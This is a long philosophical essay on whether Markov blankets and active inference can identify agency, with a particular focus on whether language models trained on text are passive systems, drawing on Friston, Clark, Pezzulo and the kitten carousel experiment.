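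Here y denotes the external states, x the internal states, s the sensory states and a the active states. C_ys is how strongly the sensory states affect the external states, and the other Cs follow the same pattern. ς² is the strength of the random disturbances, and the superscript T denotes the transpose of a matrix. The blanket is exact only if H_yx is zero.

The formula supports the newspaper explanation, since dependence across the boundary remains when the same part of the boundary acts on both sides. The dependence disappears in a one-way loop, where the outside affects the sensory states, the sensory states affect the inside, the inside affects the active states, and the active states affect the outside. It also disappears if the boundary has two layers, with the sensory states connected only to the outside and the active states only to the inside. In other cases, it disappears only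 if the terms happen to cancel.

Both exceptions raise some difficulty for Friston. Aguilera and colleagues find that the one-way loop breaks the requirements on Q. The two-layer boundary can meet them, but only if each influence between neighbouring groups of states has an equal influence in return. This is an odd requirement for an animal, since the sun warms a lizard's skin far more than the skin warms the sun. Biehl and colleagues add that in a two-layer boundary the sensory states can't act directly on the inside, nor the active states on the outside, so the names "sensory" and "active" are doubtful. Friston and colleagues reply that such boundaries may be everywhere in systems with short-range interactions. Their picture of a cell has this structure, with the membrane's surface lying over the filaments.

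Another objection is that the free energy principle describes the average rate at which states change, given the blanket, which differs from the rate at which the most likely state changes. The second rate depends on what the blanket is doing and therefore on the system's history. When Aguilera and colleagues simulated both, the path built from average rates drifted like a random walk, but the real path did not. For weak couplings, to a first approximation, the two rates agree only if there is no randomness and the agent observes its environment without affecting it. That rules out action, which the argument was supposed to explain. They compare the claim about averages to saying that a population maximises its fitness on average, which reveals little about what one organism will do next.

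The defenders dispute how much this matters. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, reply that how rare blankets are depends on which systems one expects to find in nature. If each part of a large system interacts only with its neighbours, most of the terms that could prevent a blanket are zero, and the probability that all of them are zero approaches one as the system grows. They leave to future work whether realistic models are like this. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, grant that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves, but say that the critics misread the relation between surprise and free energy.

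Newer versions of the principle describe whole paths through time. They still assume a boundary, but according to Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, they no longer need to assume a steady state.

Biehl and colleagues say that their criticisms do not apply to approaches that assume from the start that the agent minimises free energy, so active inference as a way of designing agents is unaffected. Their criticisms cast doubt on the claim that a boundary and persistence are enough to produce something that looks like inference. Finding a Markov blanket in a language model would therefore not by itself show that anything inside the blanket tracks the world.

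### A modeller's tool or a real boundary?

Even where the mathematics works, someone has to choose the variables. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the literature uses "Markov blanket" for two different things. A Pearl blanket, as they call it, is a feature of a model that scientists use to simplify calculations. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a boundary in the world, like a membrane, that separates a thing from its surroundings. They think writers on the free energy principle often confuse the two, treating a feature of the model as a boundary in the world.

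They trace the slide to Friston's simulation, in *Life as we know it*, of a "primordial soup" of particles that interact at short range, both mechanically and electrochemically, and settle into a blob. He drew up a table of which particles affected which electrochemically, picked the eight most densely connected as the internal states, and traced their parents, children and co-parents to find the blanket. In a picture of the soup, the blanket particles surround the internal ones, much as a membrane would.

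Bruineberg and colleagues object that Friston gave no reason for leaving the mechanical forces out of the table and decided in advance how many particles would count as internal. The blanket's resemblance to a membrane is also unsurprising, because when particles affect only their neighbours, the ones that interact with a cluster will be the ones around it.

The knee reflex is a harder case for reading an agent's boundary off a network. If the brain's command is an internal state of the patient, the doctor's hammer blow is part of the patient's blanket, because it is another possible cause of the spinal neurons' firing. We could count the spinal neurons as internal too, but then the stranger's kick has the status that the hammer blow had. A more detailed model would move the boundary again. The hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine, and each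 link added to the model changes which step comes last before the neurons.

Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that proponents face a dilemma. If blankets are modelling tools, they are uncontroversial but can't be used to determine where an organism or a mind ends. If they are real boundaries, proponents need further premises about which variables matter, and the philosophical conclusions depend on those premises. Friston could answer, as he does about "as if" inference, that a description can be exact at a suitable scale. But the definition of a blanket doesn't help anyone choose that scale.

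This seems right, and it applies to language models. The weights, a running process, the character and the whole system with its tools are four choices of what to call internal. We would have to search for a blanket separately for each, and finding one wouldn't show that the choice was right.

### Too many agents

In a passage that Bruineberg and colleagues quote, *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) says that we can think of any system with a Markov blanket as an agent, perhaps a rudimentary one, that gathers evidence for its own existence. This criterion is far too broad to serve as a test of agency.

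James Watt fitted steam engines with a governor, a spindle with two weighted arms that the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, so the engine slows down. If it runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens. The spindle's speed can serve as the sensory state, the angle of the arms as the internal state, the valve as the active state and the engine as the outside world. The influences run roughly one way round a loop, and Aguilera and colleagues found that a blanket survives in some arrangements of this kind, at least when the couplings are weak. Few people would call the governor an agent in any sense that matters for chatbots, even though one could say that it expects a certain speed, as with Friston's thermostat.

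The definition is also symmetrical, because swapping the labels "internal" and "external" leaves the formula for a blanket unchanged. The cell's active states become the fluid's sensory states, and its sensory states become the fluid's active states. So if having a blanket makes the cell an agent that infers the state of the fluid, the fluid is also an agent that infers the state of the cell. By the same reasoning, the lizard's desert would have beliefs about the lizard, and a server on which a language model runs a command would be as much an agent as the model.

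A proponent can accept all this and call nearly everything that persists an "agent", using other measures to capture the interesting differences. Bruineberg and colleagues note that some recent work uses "sensory" and "active" in such a minimal sense that an electron could in principle "observe" a proton. They worry that a formalism that applies so widely may offer no particular insight into cognition.

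The mathematical critics' objection applies if a blanket must be exact, in which case many living things may not have one. The objection that the test is too liberal applies if a rough blanket is enough, because it is then hard to think of a stable object without one, and Friston's candle flame is a rare exception. A rough blanket may still be necessary for agency, since something has to do the acting. But distinguishing a lizard from a mechanical governor requires stricter criteria, such as Kirchhoff and colleagues' idea that organisms act to minimise expected free energy.

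### Blankets that come in degrees

If exact blankets are rare, they could be treated as a matter of degree. Possati proposes Markov blanket density, ρ(x), which has a value between 0 and 1 at every point in space. It measures how close inside and outside are to being independent given a local blanket, relative to an observer and a scale of observation. Possati says that no inference across the boundary is possible where ρ is 1. Where ρ is lower, inference is possible, and agents tend to move towards regions of low density because they are more closely coupled to their surroundings there. On this view, the free energy principle is a regularity that holds in some places rather than a law about everything that persists.

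The general idea is sensible, but the proposal seems to confuse independence with isolation. In the sugar example, the blanket is perfect because the enzyme and the sugar are exactly independent given the receptor's state. Yet the enzyme is on 74% of the time in rich fluid and 26% in poor fluid, because the receptor passes the information on. Friston's argument requires a blanket to work this way. Possati treats complete independence given the blanket as the point where inference stops, which would be true of a cell sealed off from its surroundings but not of one with a working membrane.

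A more natural scale would measure how much internal and external states still depend on each other given the blanket. The sugar example would score zero and the four-variable counterexample 0.15. One could then ask how high the score can get before the inference argument stops being a useful approximation, which seems a better question than whether a blanket exists. But a low score wouldn't make something an agent, since a well-made governor might score lower than a cell.

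## What an agent needs beyond a boundary

If governors and thermostats can have Markov blankets, something else must distinguish them from lizards. Proponents of active inference have suggested several further conditions for agency. Most concern the generative model inside the boundary, particularly whether it includes the effects of the system's own actions.

### Pendulums and riverbanks

Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same movable beam tend to fall into step, as Christiaan Huygens noticed in the 17th century. The beam serves as a blanket, because each clock affects the other only by moving it. Once the clocks are synchronised, an observer can work out the state of one from the state of the other, and so can describe each as a model of the other. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that the clocks are doing active inference but call it "mere" active inference,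 because a clock can't change how it is coupled to its surroundings.

Adaptive active inference requires a model that predicts what would happen under different actions, and a way of choosing the action with the lowest expected free energy. For example, an animal on a riverbank that can't swim can't safely learn by trial what happens if it jumps in, so its model has to cover outcomes it has never observed. An animal with no expectations about water might go in out of curiosity. If it drowns, natural selection favours relatives that expect to stay on land, and a few generations later the species keeps away from the edge.

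The clocks and Watt's governor clearly fail this test. Whether the animal passes is less certain. If selection has made the whole species avoid water, a reflex could keep the animal away from rivers just as well, without the animal predicting that it would drown. One could test whether the animal compares outcomes by laying a plank across the river, with food on the far side, and seeing whether the animal changes its behaviour without retraining.

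### Looking further ahead

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, turn this distinction into a scale by ranking systems on "temporal thickness", which is how far into the past and future a system's generative model reaches. They start from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between animals that act for a purpose, such as a bird setting off on migration, and historical processes such as evolution, which have results but no purposes.

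Beni and Friston think one can describe both the weather and evolution as minimising free energy. Neither has goals, in their view, because a goal is a future state that may not come about, and having one requires a model of what one's actions would lead to. An animal that weighs several courses of action has such a model. A thermostat only corrects a deviation that has already occurred, so its goal-directedness is more rudimentary.

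A scale describes agency better than a sharp line does, but authors disagree about where to put things on it. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that biological systems must have models with temporal depth, which seems to include single cells, whereas Beni and Friston give a single cell as an example of something that may lack advanced agency. Depth also can't be the only measure, because a chess program looks many moves ahead, further than most animals plan, but only in a tiny world where it always knows where the pieces are.

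### Inferring one's own actions

A different condition concerns how the parts of a system influence one another. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, call anything with a Markov blanket a "particle" and sort particles into kinds. An inert particle has no active states, so nobody outside could tell whether it was inferring anything. Their example is the interior of a black hole. An active particle can affect its surroundings.

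Some active particles are also "strange". In a strange particle, random disturbances are negligible and the active states have no direct influence on the internal states. The inside can therefore learn what the particle is doing only from the effects on its senses, and its beliefs have to cover its own actions as well as the outside world:

q(ψ, a) = p(ψ, a | s)

As before, ψ, a and s are the external, active and sensory states. A cell whose chemistry responds directly to the filaments under its membrane would not be strange in this sense, because its internal states wouldn't need to infer what the filaments were doing.

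Their example of a strange particle is a fish. To an observer, the fish seems to be hunting for food. They suggest that, from the fish's point of view, it is carried through the water and food happens to reach its mouth. It expects this to happen, and its movements fulfil the expectation, but it doesn't know that it is the one moving. They add that a fish could learn to connect its neural signals with what follows, and that knowing that one caused an action takes a deeper model.

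In one simulation by Friston and colleagues, an agent with a jointed arm produced something like handwriting by fulfilling its expectations about where its finger would go. One of its internal states became active during downstrokes but not upstrokes. When the agent received only the visual part of the same movement, as if it were watching someone else write, that state responded again after a slight delay. They compare this to mirror neurons. Because it responds in both cases, this state alone doesn't distinguish writing from watching.

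The condition is weaker than it sounds. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the air temperature changes and works a switch that controls the heating. The switch doesn't bend the strip, so the heating affects the strip only by warming the air. An observer could read each position of the strip as a probability that the heating is on, and the thermostat would then seem to count as strange. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that sentience in their sense can be as trivial as a thermostat's. They separate such cases from more interesting ones by time horizon. A microbe drifting towards food responds more or less reflexively, while a curious animal takes account of a longer future.

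### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these ideas in a three-part classification. It uses "sentient" in a technical sense that doesn't imply feeling.

| Behaviour | What selects the action | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | The present stimulus, with no forecast of what the action will lead to | A thermostat |
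| Sentient | The predicted sensory consequences of each action | Perhaps an insect |
| Intentional | Predicted consequences, restricted to those that keep an intended state within reach | Perhaps a mammal |

A sentient agent chooses action u with probability proportional to exp(−G(u)), where G is expected free energy. For an intentional agent, the probability is proportional to exp(−G(u) − H(u)), where H is a large penalty on moves that lead away from the goal. The agent identifies these moves by working backwards from the goal. It lists the states from which it could reach the goal in one move, then in two, and so on until its present state appears on the list. It then rules out any next move that would take it off the shortest route and chooses among the rest according to G.

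They applied this to a 2022 experiment in which neurons grown in a dish learned to play the video game Pong. Electrodes signalled the ball's position to the neurons, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. After a miss, the neurons received either random noise or no stimulation.

The simulated player received a board of 5 by 6 squares as input, with no information that it controlled the paddle. It missed every ball for the first 150 time steps, then began to play rallies of up to seven hits. It had no preference for hitting the ball, but it had learned that some states led to unpredictable input, and it avoided them because they have a high expected free energy. On a wider, shallower board, where it had to move earlier, its rallies lasted four hits at most. When Friston and colleagues made hitting the ball an intended state, it played fluently on that board after about three minutes of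 simulated time. The real neurons never played that well, so Friston and colleagues suggest that the neurons were sentient but not intentional.

The difference was larger in a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about rearranging balls on three towers. Two agents attempted the same 100 problems, each evaluating only its next move. The agent that preferred observations matching the target solved problems of up to four moves. The agent with the target as an intended state solved all 100, including some that took eight moves.

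This shows that an intended state can replace a lot of forward search, but not that an observer can recognise intentional behaviour by watching it. The puzzle has 360 arrangements, so a table of about 130,000 entries could list the right move for every combination of arrangement and target. An agent using this table would make equally good moves, but Friston and colleagues would class it as reactive, because they give agents that look up their actions in a table as an example of reactive behaviour. Their categories describe how a system produces its behaviour, so applying them to an unfamiliar system requires looking inside it.

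They also say that learning from reward can't explain this behaviour, because nobody rewarded the simulated player. That is true of the simulation, but the original experimenters had decided that noise would follow a miss. If noise had followed a hit, the same principle would have favoured missing the ball. For an agent that finds unpredictability aversive, noise after a miss works much like a penalty.

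### Three criteria and a maze

The most direct attempt to apply active inference to agency in AI is *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026), whose subtitle asks whether the theory offers "a method for phenotyping agency in AI systems". Phenotyping here means identifying which features of a system's model explain its behaviour, as some psychiatrists do with models of mental disorders. Wilson and colleagues, who include Friston, think the usual definition of an AI agent relies too heavily on autonomy and goal-directedness. Drawing on the philosopher Donald Davidson, they propose three criteria:

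- Intentionality: the system acts on its own beliefs and desires.
- Rationality: its decisions follow from its understanding of the world.
- Explainability: an observer can explain its actions as effects of its beliefs, desires and understanding.

Someone who turns on the kitchen light because they want to eat and believe the fridge is in the kitchen meets all three. An active inference agent meets them through its beliefs about hidden states, its prior preferences and its use of expected free energy, all of which an observer can inspect.

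As a measure of agency they use empowerment, which Daniel Polani, one of the authors, helped to introduce in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that a system's choice of action could carry about its next observation:

Empowerment = max I(A; O)

A is the action, O is the next observation, I is the mutual information between them, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If a system has four actions and each leads to a different, predictable observation, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If every action leads to the same observation, its empowerment is zero.

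They calculate this for a simplified T-maze, a standard task in psychology. One arm of the maze has cheese and the other has an electric shock, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. A cue at the bottom shows where the cheese is. The agent has two moves and three actions: left, right and cue. If it enters an arm, it is stuck there and keeps getting the same observation.

| Situation | Result of going left | Result of going right | Result of going to the cue | Empowerment |
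|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Cheese or shock | Cheese or shock | "Left" or "right" | 1 bit |
| In an arm, having found cheese | Cheese | Cheese | Cheese | 0 bits |
| At the cue, having seen "right" | Shock | Cheese | "Right" | 1.585 bits |

At the start, going left and going right have the same expected results, so the agent effectively has two actions (log₂ 2 = 1). In an arm, it effectively has one. After it has seen the cue, all three actions lead to different observations (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585). Wilson and colleagues describe these three situations as intermediate, low and high agency, respectively.

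Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, explains that empowerment combines the variety of outcomes with control over them. It does this through mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the next observation before an action is chosen, minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. At the start of the maze, if the agent chooses the cue half the time, all four observations are equally likely. The uncertainty is then 2 bits, and 1 bit remains once the action is known, so the mutual information is 1 bit. After the cue, there are fewer possible outcomes, but the agent's action fully determines which one it gets, so the mutual information rises to 1.585 bits.

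Wilson and colleagues' main hypothesis is that exploring increases empowerment. Their agent goes to the cue because the cue provides one bit of information. It can't be planning to get the cheese, because they let it look only one step ahead. Seeing the cue increases the agent's empowerment without changing the maze. Anyone who already knew where the cheese was would calculate an empowerment of 1.585 bits at the start. The example supports their claim that knowledge gives an agent more control, at least in a maze designed to have a useful cue.

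### Is empowerment a measure of agency?

It is harder to accept these numbers as measures of agency, because all three belong to the same agent in different situations. An agent that has found the cheese scores zero, but its beliefs, preferences and way of choosing actions are still intact. A prisoner in a locked cell has little control over what happens next, but few people would conclude that the prisoner is hardly an agent.

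Wilson and colleagues partly answer this by looking at how empowerment changes. A good active inference agent that wants cheese will go to the cue and gain empowerment, while one that makes faulty inferences may enter an arm and lose empowerment. This method can compare agents, but only where information and control go together.

The measure also has trouble with preferences. The figures in the table are for *potential* empowerment, which assumes that the agent can choose its actions in any way. *Actual* empowerment depends on what the agent will do. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a footballer in front of an open goal, who could send the ball anywhere but, wanting to score, has only one real option. They grant that an agent set on cheese would have an actual empowerment of zero, since it always goes to the cue and then to the cheese.

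So potential empowerment ignores desires, and actual empowerment falls as desires become more decisive. Neither can measure intentionality as Wilson and colleagues define it. Kiefer reports an earlier claim that empowerment is the special case of active inference in which all plans are equally risky, which helps explain why. This special case leaves out the comparison between likely and preferred outcomes, and therefore the agent's goals.

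Empowerment scores also depend on how the researcher describes the observations. In pymdp, a widely used software library for active inference, the standard T-maze agent can observe its own position, so every action leads to a different observation and empowerment is at its maximum from the start. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about. If those are cheese, shock and neither, the three scores are again 1, 0 and 1.585. This is a sensible fix, but it requires knowing the agent's preferences before calculating its empowerment.

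A very simple machine can also get a high score. Suppose a machine presses keys at random on a keyboard with 100 keys and detects which character appears. Its potential empowerment, calculated from how the keyboard really works, is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. That is over four times the score of the agent that has seen the cue. Pressing keys at random doesn't affect the score, because the formula assumes the best possible way of choosing them.

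Empowerment is a useful measure of how much control a situation offers and how much of that control an agent knows about. Wilson and colleagues go further and argue that it should guide governance, with physical constraints for agents that score zero, direct controls and preference shaping for those in the middle, and social or normative influence for those at the top. The simulation didn't test any of these methods, and an agent can move from the middle category to the top or bottom in a single step.

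### Does an agent have to be explainable?

The criteria also have problems. Wilson and colleagues say that an active inference agent is guaranteed to be rational given its generative model, so any odd behaviour must come from mistaken beliefs or unusual preferences. If so, rationality can't distinguish one such agent from another. Friston and colleagues mention a statistical theorem that makes this problem worse. As they describe it, for any behaviour and any preferences, some prior beliefs make the behaviour optimal. A rationality test therefore needs independent evidence about what the system believes.

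Explainability is more troublesome for AI. Davidson required that beliefs and desires cause the action, and Wilson and colleagues sometimes put it that way, but their list of criteria defines explainability as an observer's *ability* to explain the action. A system could meet Davidson's requirement and fail the listed criterion if its beliefs and desires caused its actions but nobody knew how to find them. Humans were in this position for most of history, and to a large extent still are.

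The same step appears in the work on intentional behaviour, where Friston and colleagues write that "a baby (or unexplainable neural network) could not, by definition, act intentionally". They reason that it lacks a precise model of hidden states, or any means of specifying an intended one. That may be true of babies, but when we can't explain a neural network, we don't know whether it has such a model. If a definition treats a network as lacking a model because we can't explain it, large neural networks will fail however they behave, and could start to pass when researchers develop better tools for inspecting them, even if the networks haven't changed.

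An agent's actions must have the right kind of internal causes. Explainability matters here as evidence, because it affects how confident we can be that a system's actions have such causes. It also makes the system easier to govern, since people can inspect it.

### Something to lose

The shock doesn't harm the agent in the T-maze, because it is just an observation to which the researchers gave a low probability. For the animal on the riverbank, a bad choice can end its life and the model along with it. Having something at stake doesn't follow from having preferences or from planning. A thermostat may have a preference in a minimal sense, but an hour at the wrong temperature doesn't harm it. A cell may not plan, yet it falls apart if it stops maintaining its membrane.

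Curiosity doesn't give an agent stakes either. Kiefer discusses agents designed only to reach the widest possible variety of future actions and states. In simulations these agents avoid dying, apparently without having been given a wish to live, but the programmers had represented death as a state in which nothing further happens. Kiefer points out that real death breaks down the boundary between an organism and its environment and so leads to more disorder. An agent that sought only variety should therefore favor death, unless it already distinguished itself from its surroundings and was built to maintain that distinction.

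### A checklist

These proposals and the boundary itself suggest seven questions to ask about a system. No author requires all seven, and most of the answers are matters of degree. Some examples pass one test and fail another. The fish infers its movements without recognising them as its own, and the first simulated Pong player avoided unpredictable states without having the goal of hitting the ball.

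| Condition | Question | Meets it | Falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way boundary | Does the system both sense its surroundings and affect them, through channels one can identify? | A cell | An inert particle |
| Predictions conditional on action | Does it expect different observations depending on what it does? | An animal that foresees what would happen if it jumped into the river | A pendulum clock |
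| Information seeking | Will it act to reduce its uncertainty? | The T-maze agent that goes to the cue | A thermostat |
| Preferences | Does it favour some observations, and act to bring them about instead of revising its expectations? | The cold lizard that moves into the sun | A lizard that gets used to the cold |
| Planning depth | How far ahead do possible outcomes affect what it does now? | The Tower of Hanoi agent with an intended state | The simulated Pong player that avoids a miss only when one is imminent |
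| Telling its own acts from events | Does it distinguish changes it caused from changes that merely happened? | A person who can tell raising an arm from having it lifted | The fish that expects the water to bring it food |
| Stakes | Can it be damaged or destroyed if it acts badly, in ways that its own activity normally prevents? | A cell maintaining its membrane | The simulated agent that gets a shock |

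## The argument that text-trained models are passive

Most conditions in this checklist concern what a system does with its generative model. The main argument from active inference against language models begins with how the system acquired that model. In *Generating meaning* (2024, first online in 2023), Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek, Andy Clark and Karl Friston agree that brains and language models both use generative models. But they argue that genuine understanding depends on learning the model as organisms do, by acting and predicting what they will sense as a result. In their terms, systems trained on text have only passive models.

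### The premises

The paper's abstract and highlights, which MindBlog reposted in *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024), and later work by some of its authors suggest this reconstruction:

1. Organisms and generative AI systems both have generative models.
2. An organism uses its model to stay alive by acting, so the model has to capture how the organism's own actions change what it senses.
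3. An organism can intervene on the world and compare the result with its prediction, so its actions keep testing the model.
4. This testing ties the model to the world. Because the organism's survival depends on the results, it also gives the organism what the highlights call "a sense of mattering".
5. Genuine understanding requires a model with these ties.
6. A system trained on text learns from data that other people produced and selected. It doesn't have to predict the consequences of its own actions, and it can't test its model by intervening.
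7. So a system trained only on text doesn't genuinely understand.

Premises 2 to 4 are plausible, but they only show that acting is one way to connect a model to the world. Premise 5, that it is the only way, is harder to accept. Astronomers seem to understand stars, although nobody has ever acted on one. A defender of premise 5 could answer that astronomers choose where to point their telescopes, and that they learned about heat and weight as children by handling things. This is reasonable, but it concedes that people can understand things far beyond anything they have acted on, so the defender would then have to say how much acting is enough.

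Premise 6 is also a weaker claim than it seems. An animal that can't predict the effects of its actions is likely to die, and a text predictor faces no such penalty. But a system may learn things it isn't required to learn. Modeling what happens when someone drops a glass, for example, makes many sentences easier to predict, so a text predictor may learn to do it. Only experiments on the models can show how much they have learned this way.

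The conclusion is about understanding. A conclusion about agency requires a different, shorter argument: an agent must have predictions that depend on its own actions, and text-trained models have none, so they aren't agents. This argument doesn't depend on premise 5 or any theory of meaning, but anyone making it has to show that the models lack such predictions, and premise 6 is only that their training didn't require them.

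### A verbal fossil trail

Clark, the philosopher among the five, gave a popular version of the argument in a *Time* essay, *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (2024). In his example, his brain has learned to expect wailing, squirming and perhaps a scratch when he treads on his cat's tail. He also tends to see the cat when he sees his furniture, but neither sight causes the other. An animal that has to choose what to do needs to know which connections are causal, and Clark thinks acting helps it find out.

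He rejects the quick objection that ChatGPT models only text and not the world, because words describe looks, tastes and sounds and so give a text predictor real information about the world. But he thinks action is missing. At best, the system gets a "verbal fossil trail" of what people have done, made up of sentences such as "Andy trod on his cat's tail" and descriptions of what usually follows.

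The comparison between text and fossils works well. Palaeontologists can learn a lot from an extinct animal's tracks about how it walked, but they can't make one walk. Fossils also preserve bones far better than skin, and writing is similarly selective. People record that a cat scratched someone, but rarely how its tail felt underfoot just before the person shifted their weight.

Clark also compares a text predictor to someone who has the results of every previous experiment but can't run any. This comparison supports less than he wants, because experiments are interventions, and someone with all those results would know a great deal about what causes what. They would be stuck only on questions nobody had tested. Clark calls this a practical limitation and then suggests a deeper one, that biological minds plausibly anchor their knowledge to the world only by prodding it. The comparison doesn't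 support this second claim, which restates premise 5.

Clark allows that future systems might close the loop between action and perception. He notes that advertising algorithms already did something similar by posting material and adjusting to how people responded. More powerful systems that did this would begin to replace their second-hand view of the world with something closer to ours. They would still lack predictions about bodily needs like thirst, a shared culture in which to test ideas, and a picture of themselves as having beliefs. He does not consider any of these obviously out of reach for machines.

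### Four claims in one word

"Passive" can refer to how a system was trained, what it does when it runs, whether it needs anything, or whether its words mean anything. A system could be passive in one of these respects but not the others.

| Subject | Question | Relevance to agency | Relevance to understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Did the system gather its own data by acting? | Indirect | Direct, if premise 5 is true |
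| Operation | Do its outputs change what it receives next? | Direct | Indirect |
| Needs | Can things go well or badly for the system itself? | Direct, if agents must have something at stake | Direct, if understanding includes a sense of mattering |
| Meaning | Do its words connect with what they are about? | None | Direct |

*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) defines "passive" by training alone. A training regime is passive if someone other than the learner selects the data. By this definition, pretraining is passive. Training on reward is less clearly passive, because developers choose the problems but the model produces the attempts it learns from.

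Having learned passively doesn't by itself rule out agency, at least for anyone who accepts active inference. If a designer writes an active inference agent's model by hand, the agent has gathered none of that knowledge by acting, yet it can still compare plans and carry out the best one. Similarly, an animal on a riverbank can avoid drowning without first having experienced it.

How a network is run matters much more for agency than how it was trained, and two copies of the same network can be run differently. One might complete a single document and stop, while another receives the results of everything it does. Critics of the passivity argument therefore reply that a model's outputs are actions. Whether a system has needs of its own is a separate question.

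Meaning is irrelevant to agency because many agents, such as the cold lizard, act without words. Understanding also doesn't require a present ability to act, since someone who becomes completely paralysed still knows what a cup is. This case doesn't refute premise 5, because the person has handled cups before, but it shows that the premise is about how understanding develops rather than what a system is doing now.

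*Neural representation in active inference* (2024), another paper from Pezzulo's circle, makes a similar distinction. According to the paper, organisms use generative models to get around in the world, "not (or not solely) to understand it". Some of these models may only predict the outcomes of actions, while others reconstruct the surroundings in detail.

Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, write that current generative models can't choose what to read or direct their own learning, and then add that they have no intentions. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, since a pupil who has to follow a fixed syllabus can still have intentions. The models may well have none, but showing that requires an argument about how they operate.

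### Sensorimotor contingencies

Premise 4 relies on an older idea about how movement ties perception to the world. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), J. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë propose that seeing is a way of acting, in which people explore their surroundings with a mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, the laws by which sensations change as one moves. They oppose the view that people see by building a picture of the world inside their heads.

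When a person walks towards a door, its image on the retina grows. When they shut their eyes, the door disappears from view but a radio sounds the same, so vision and hearing follow different laws relating movement to sensation. One can write such a law as a conditional probability, p(next sensation | present sensation, movement). O'Regan and Noë add that the brain doesn't need a detailed inner copy of the scene, because a person can look at the world again. They use these laws to explain why seeing feels different from hearing, which is a question about conscious experience, not agency.

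A simple case shows why it helps to know one's own movements. Suppose an object moves by an angle m while an animal's head turns by an angle h, both measured to the left. The object then shifts in the animal's view by

d = m − h

If the object shifts 10° to the left in an animal's view, the object may have moved 10° left, the head may have turned 10° right, or both may have contributed. The animal can't tell which from the view alone, but if it knows how far it turned its head, it can work out how far the object moved.

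Text contains many statements of sensorimotor laws, such as that things look bigger from close up. A text-trained model could master these laws in the sense of being able to say what would happen, but reading isn't enough to master using them while moving, as a driver does when judging a gap in traffic. O'Regan and Noë's account of seeing requires this practical mastery, so it gives a strong reason to doubt that a language model sees and a weaker reason to doubt that it knows anything about seeing.

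### The kitten carousel

The experiment that made this idea famous dates from 1963. Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020), in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, recount how Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten could walk around, and a mechanism carried the other along with it, so both saw much the same things. The passive kitten could move its legs, but this didn't affect where it went.

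Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a surface with a shallow drop on one side and what looks like a deep one on the other. The active kittens distinguished the two sides, but the passive kittens showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that an animal has to produce its own movements to develop visually guided behaviour. In Held's view, a kitten learns how its motor commands correspond to changes in what it sees, and the passive kittens had no reliable correspondence to learn.

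A later experiment is evidence against the idea that the passive kittens failed only because they had become generally timid about moving. Each kitten had one eye open while it walked and the other open while the apparatus carried it. The same kitten then passed the tests using the eye that had been open while it walked, but failed using the other.

Held found a similar pattern in people wearing prisms that shifted their view to one side. Those who walked around learned to correct for the shift, but those in wheelchairs did not, whether an experimenter pushed them or they controlled the chair themselves. Held and his colleague concluded that the feedback has to come from the kind of movement the person is relearning, which here was walking.

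These results are less secure than the experiment's fame suggests. Several laboratories found no significant difference between active and passive movement, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all. The psychologist James Gibson thought passive movement should be enough, because the body also senses movements that someone else imposes on it.

Another team suspected that the carousel's passive kittens had merely paid less attention to their surroundings. They let some kittens that couldn't walk watch toy cars race round a track. Those kittens later avoided the deep side of the cliff, while less attentive ones with similar exposure to light did not. Bermejo and colleagues point out that the kittens watching the cars often moved their heads, so attention and movement are hard to separate. They had the same trouble in their own experiment, in which an experimenter guided blindfolded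 people's arms towards a sound. One of the "passive" participants said afterwards that she had been practically asleep, while another had followed every movement closely.

Bermejo and colleagues conclude that activity comes in degrees and has at least three parts: starting a movement, controlling it and monitoring it. They also distinguish three meanings of "learning needs action". Action might make learning easier, be necessary for learning, or be part of what learning is. Premise 5 requires the second or third meaning. By the early 1970s, researchers on adaptation seem to have agreed on the first, that moving helps because it supplies useful information.

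### Is a language model like the passive kitten?

Pretraining can be compared to the kitten carousel experiment, with humanity as the active kitten that walks and the network as the passive kitten that rides. The network is much worse off than the passive kitten in one respect, because it receives no visual input. But it is better off in another, because text often records both what people did and what happened next. The passive kitten saw what the active kitten saw but had no record of how the active kitten was moving its legs.

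The passive kittens' deficits were also smaller than the analogy requires. They failed to guide their movements by sight, but this doesn't show that they understood nothing, or even that they saw differently. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* reports the objection that both kittens may have had the same visual experience, and that the passive one had not learned to connect it to motor commands. Although its training in the carousel was passive, that kitten was certainly still an agent in the ordinary sense, since it got hungry and could walk.

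If inattention was the real cause, the analogy is even weaker, because a bored kitten can ignore what it sees, while pretraining adjusts a network's weights to fit the text whether or not the text is interesting.

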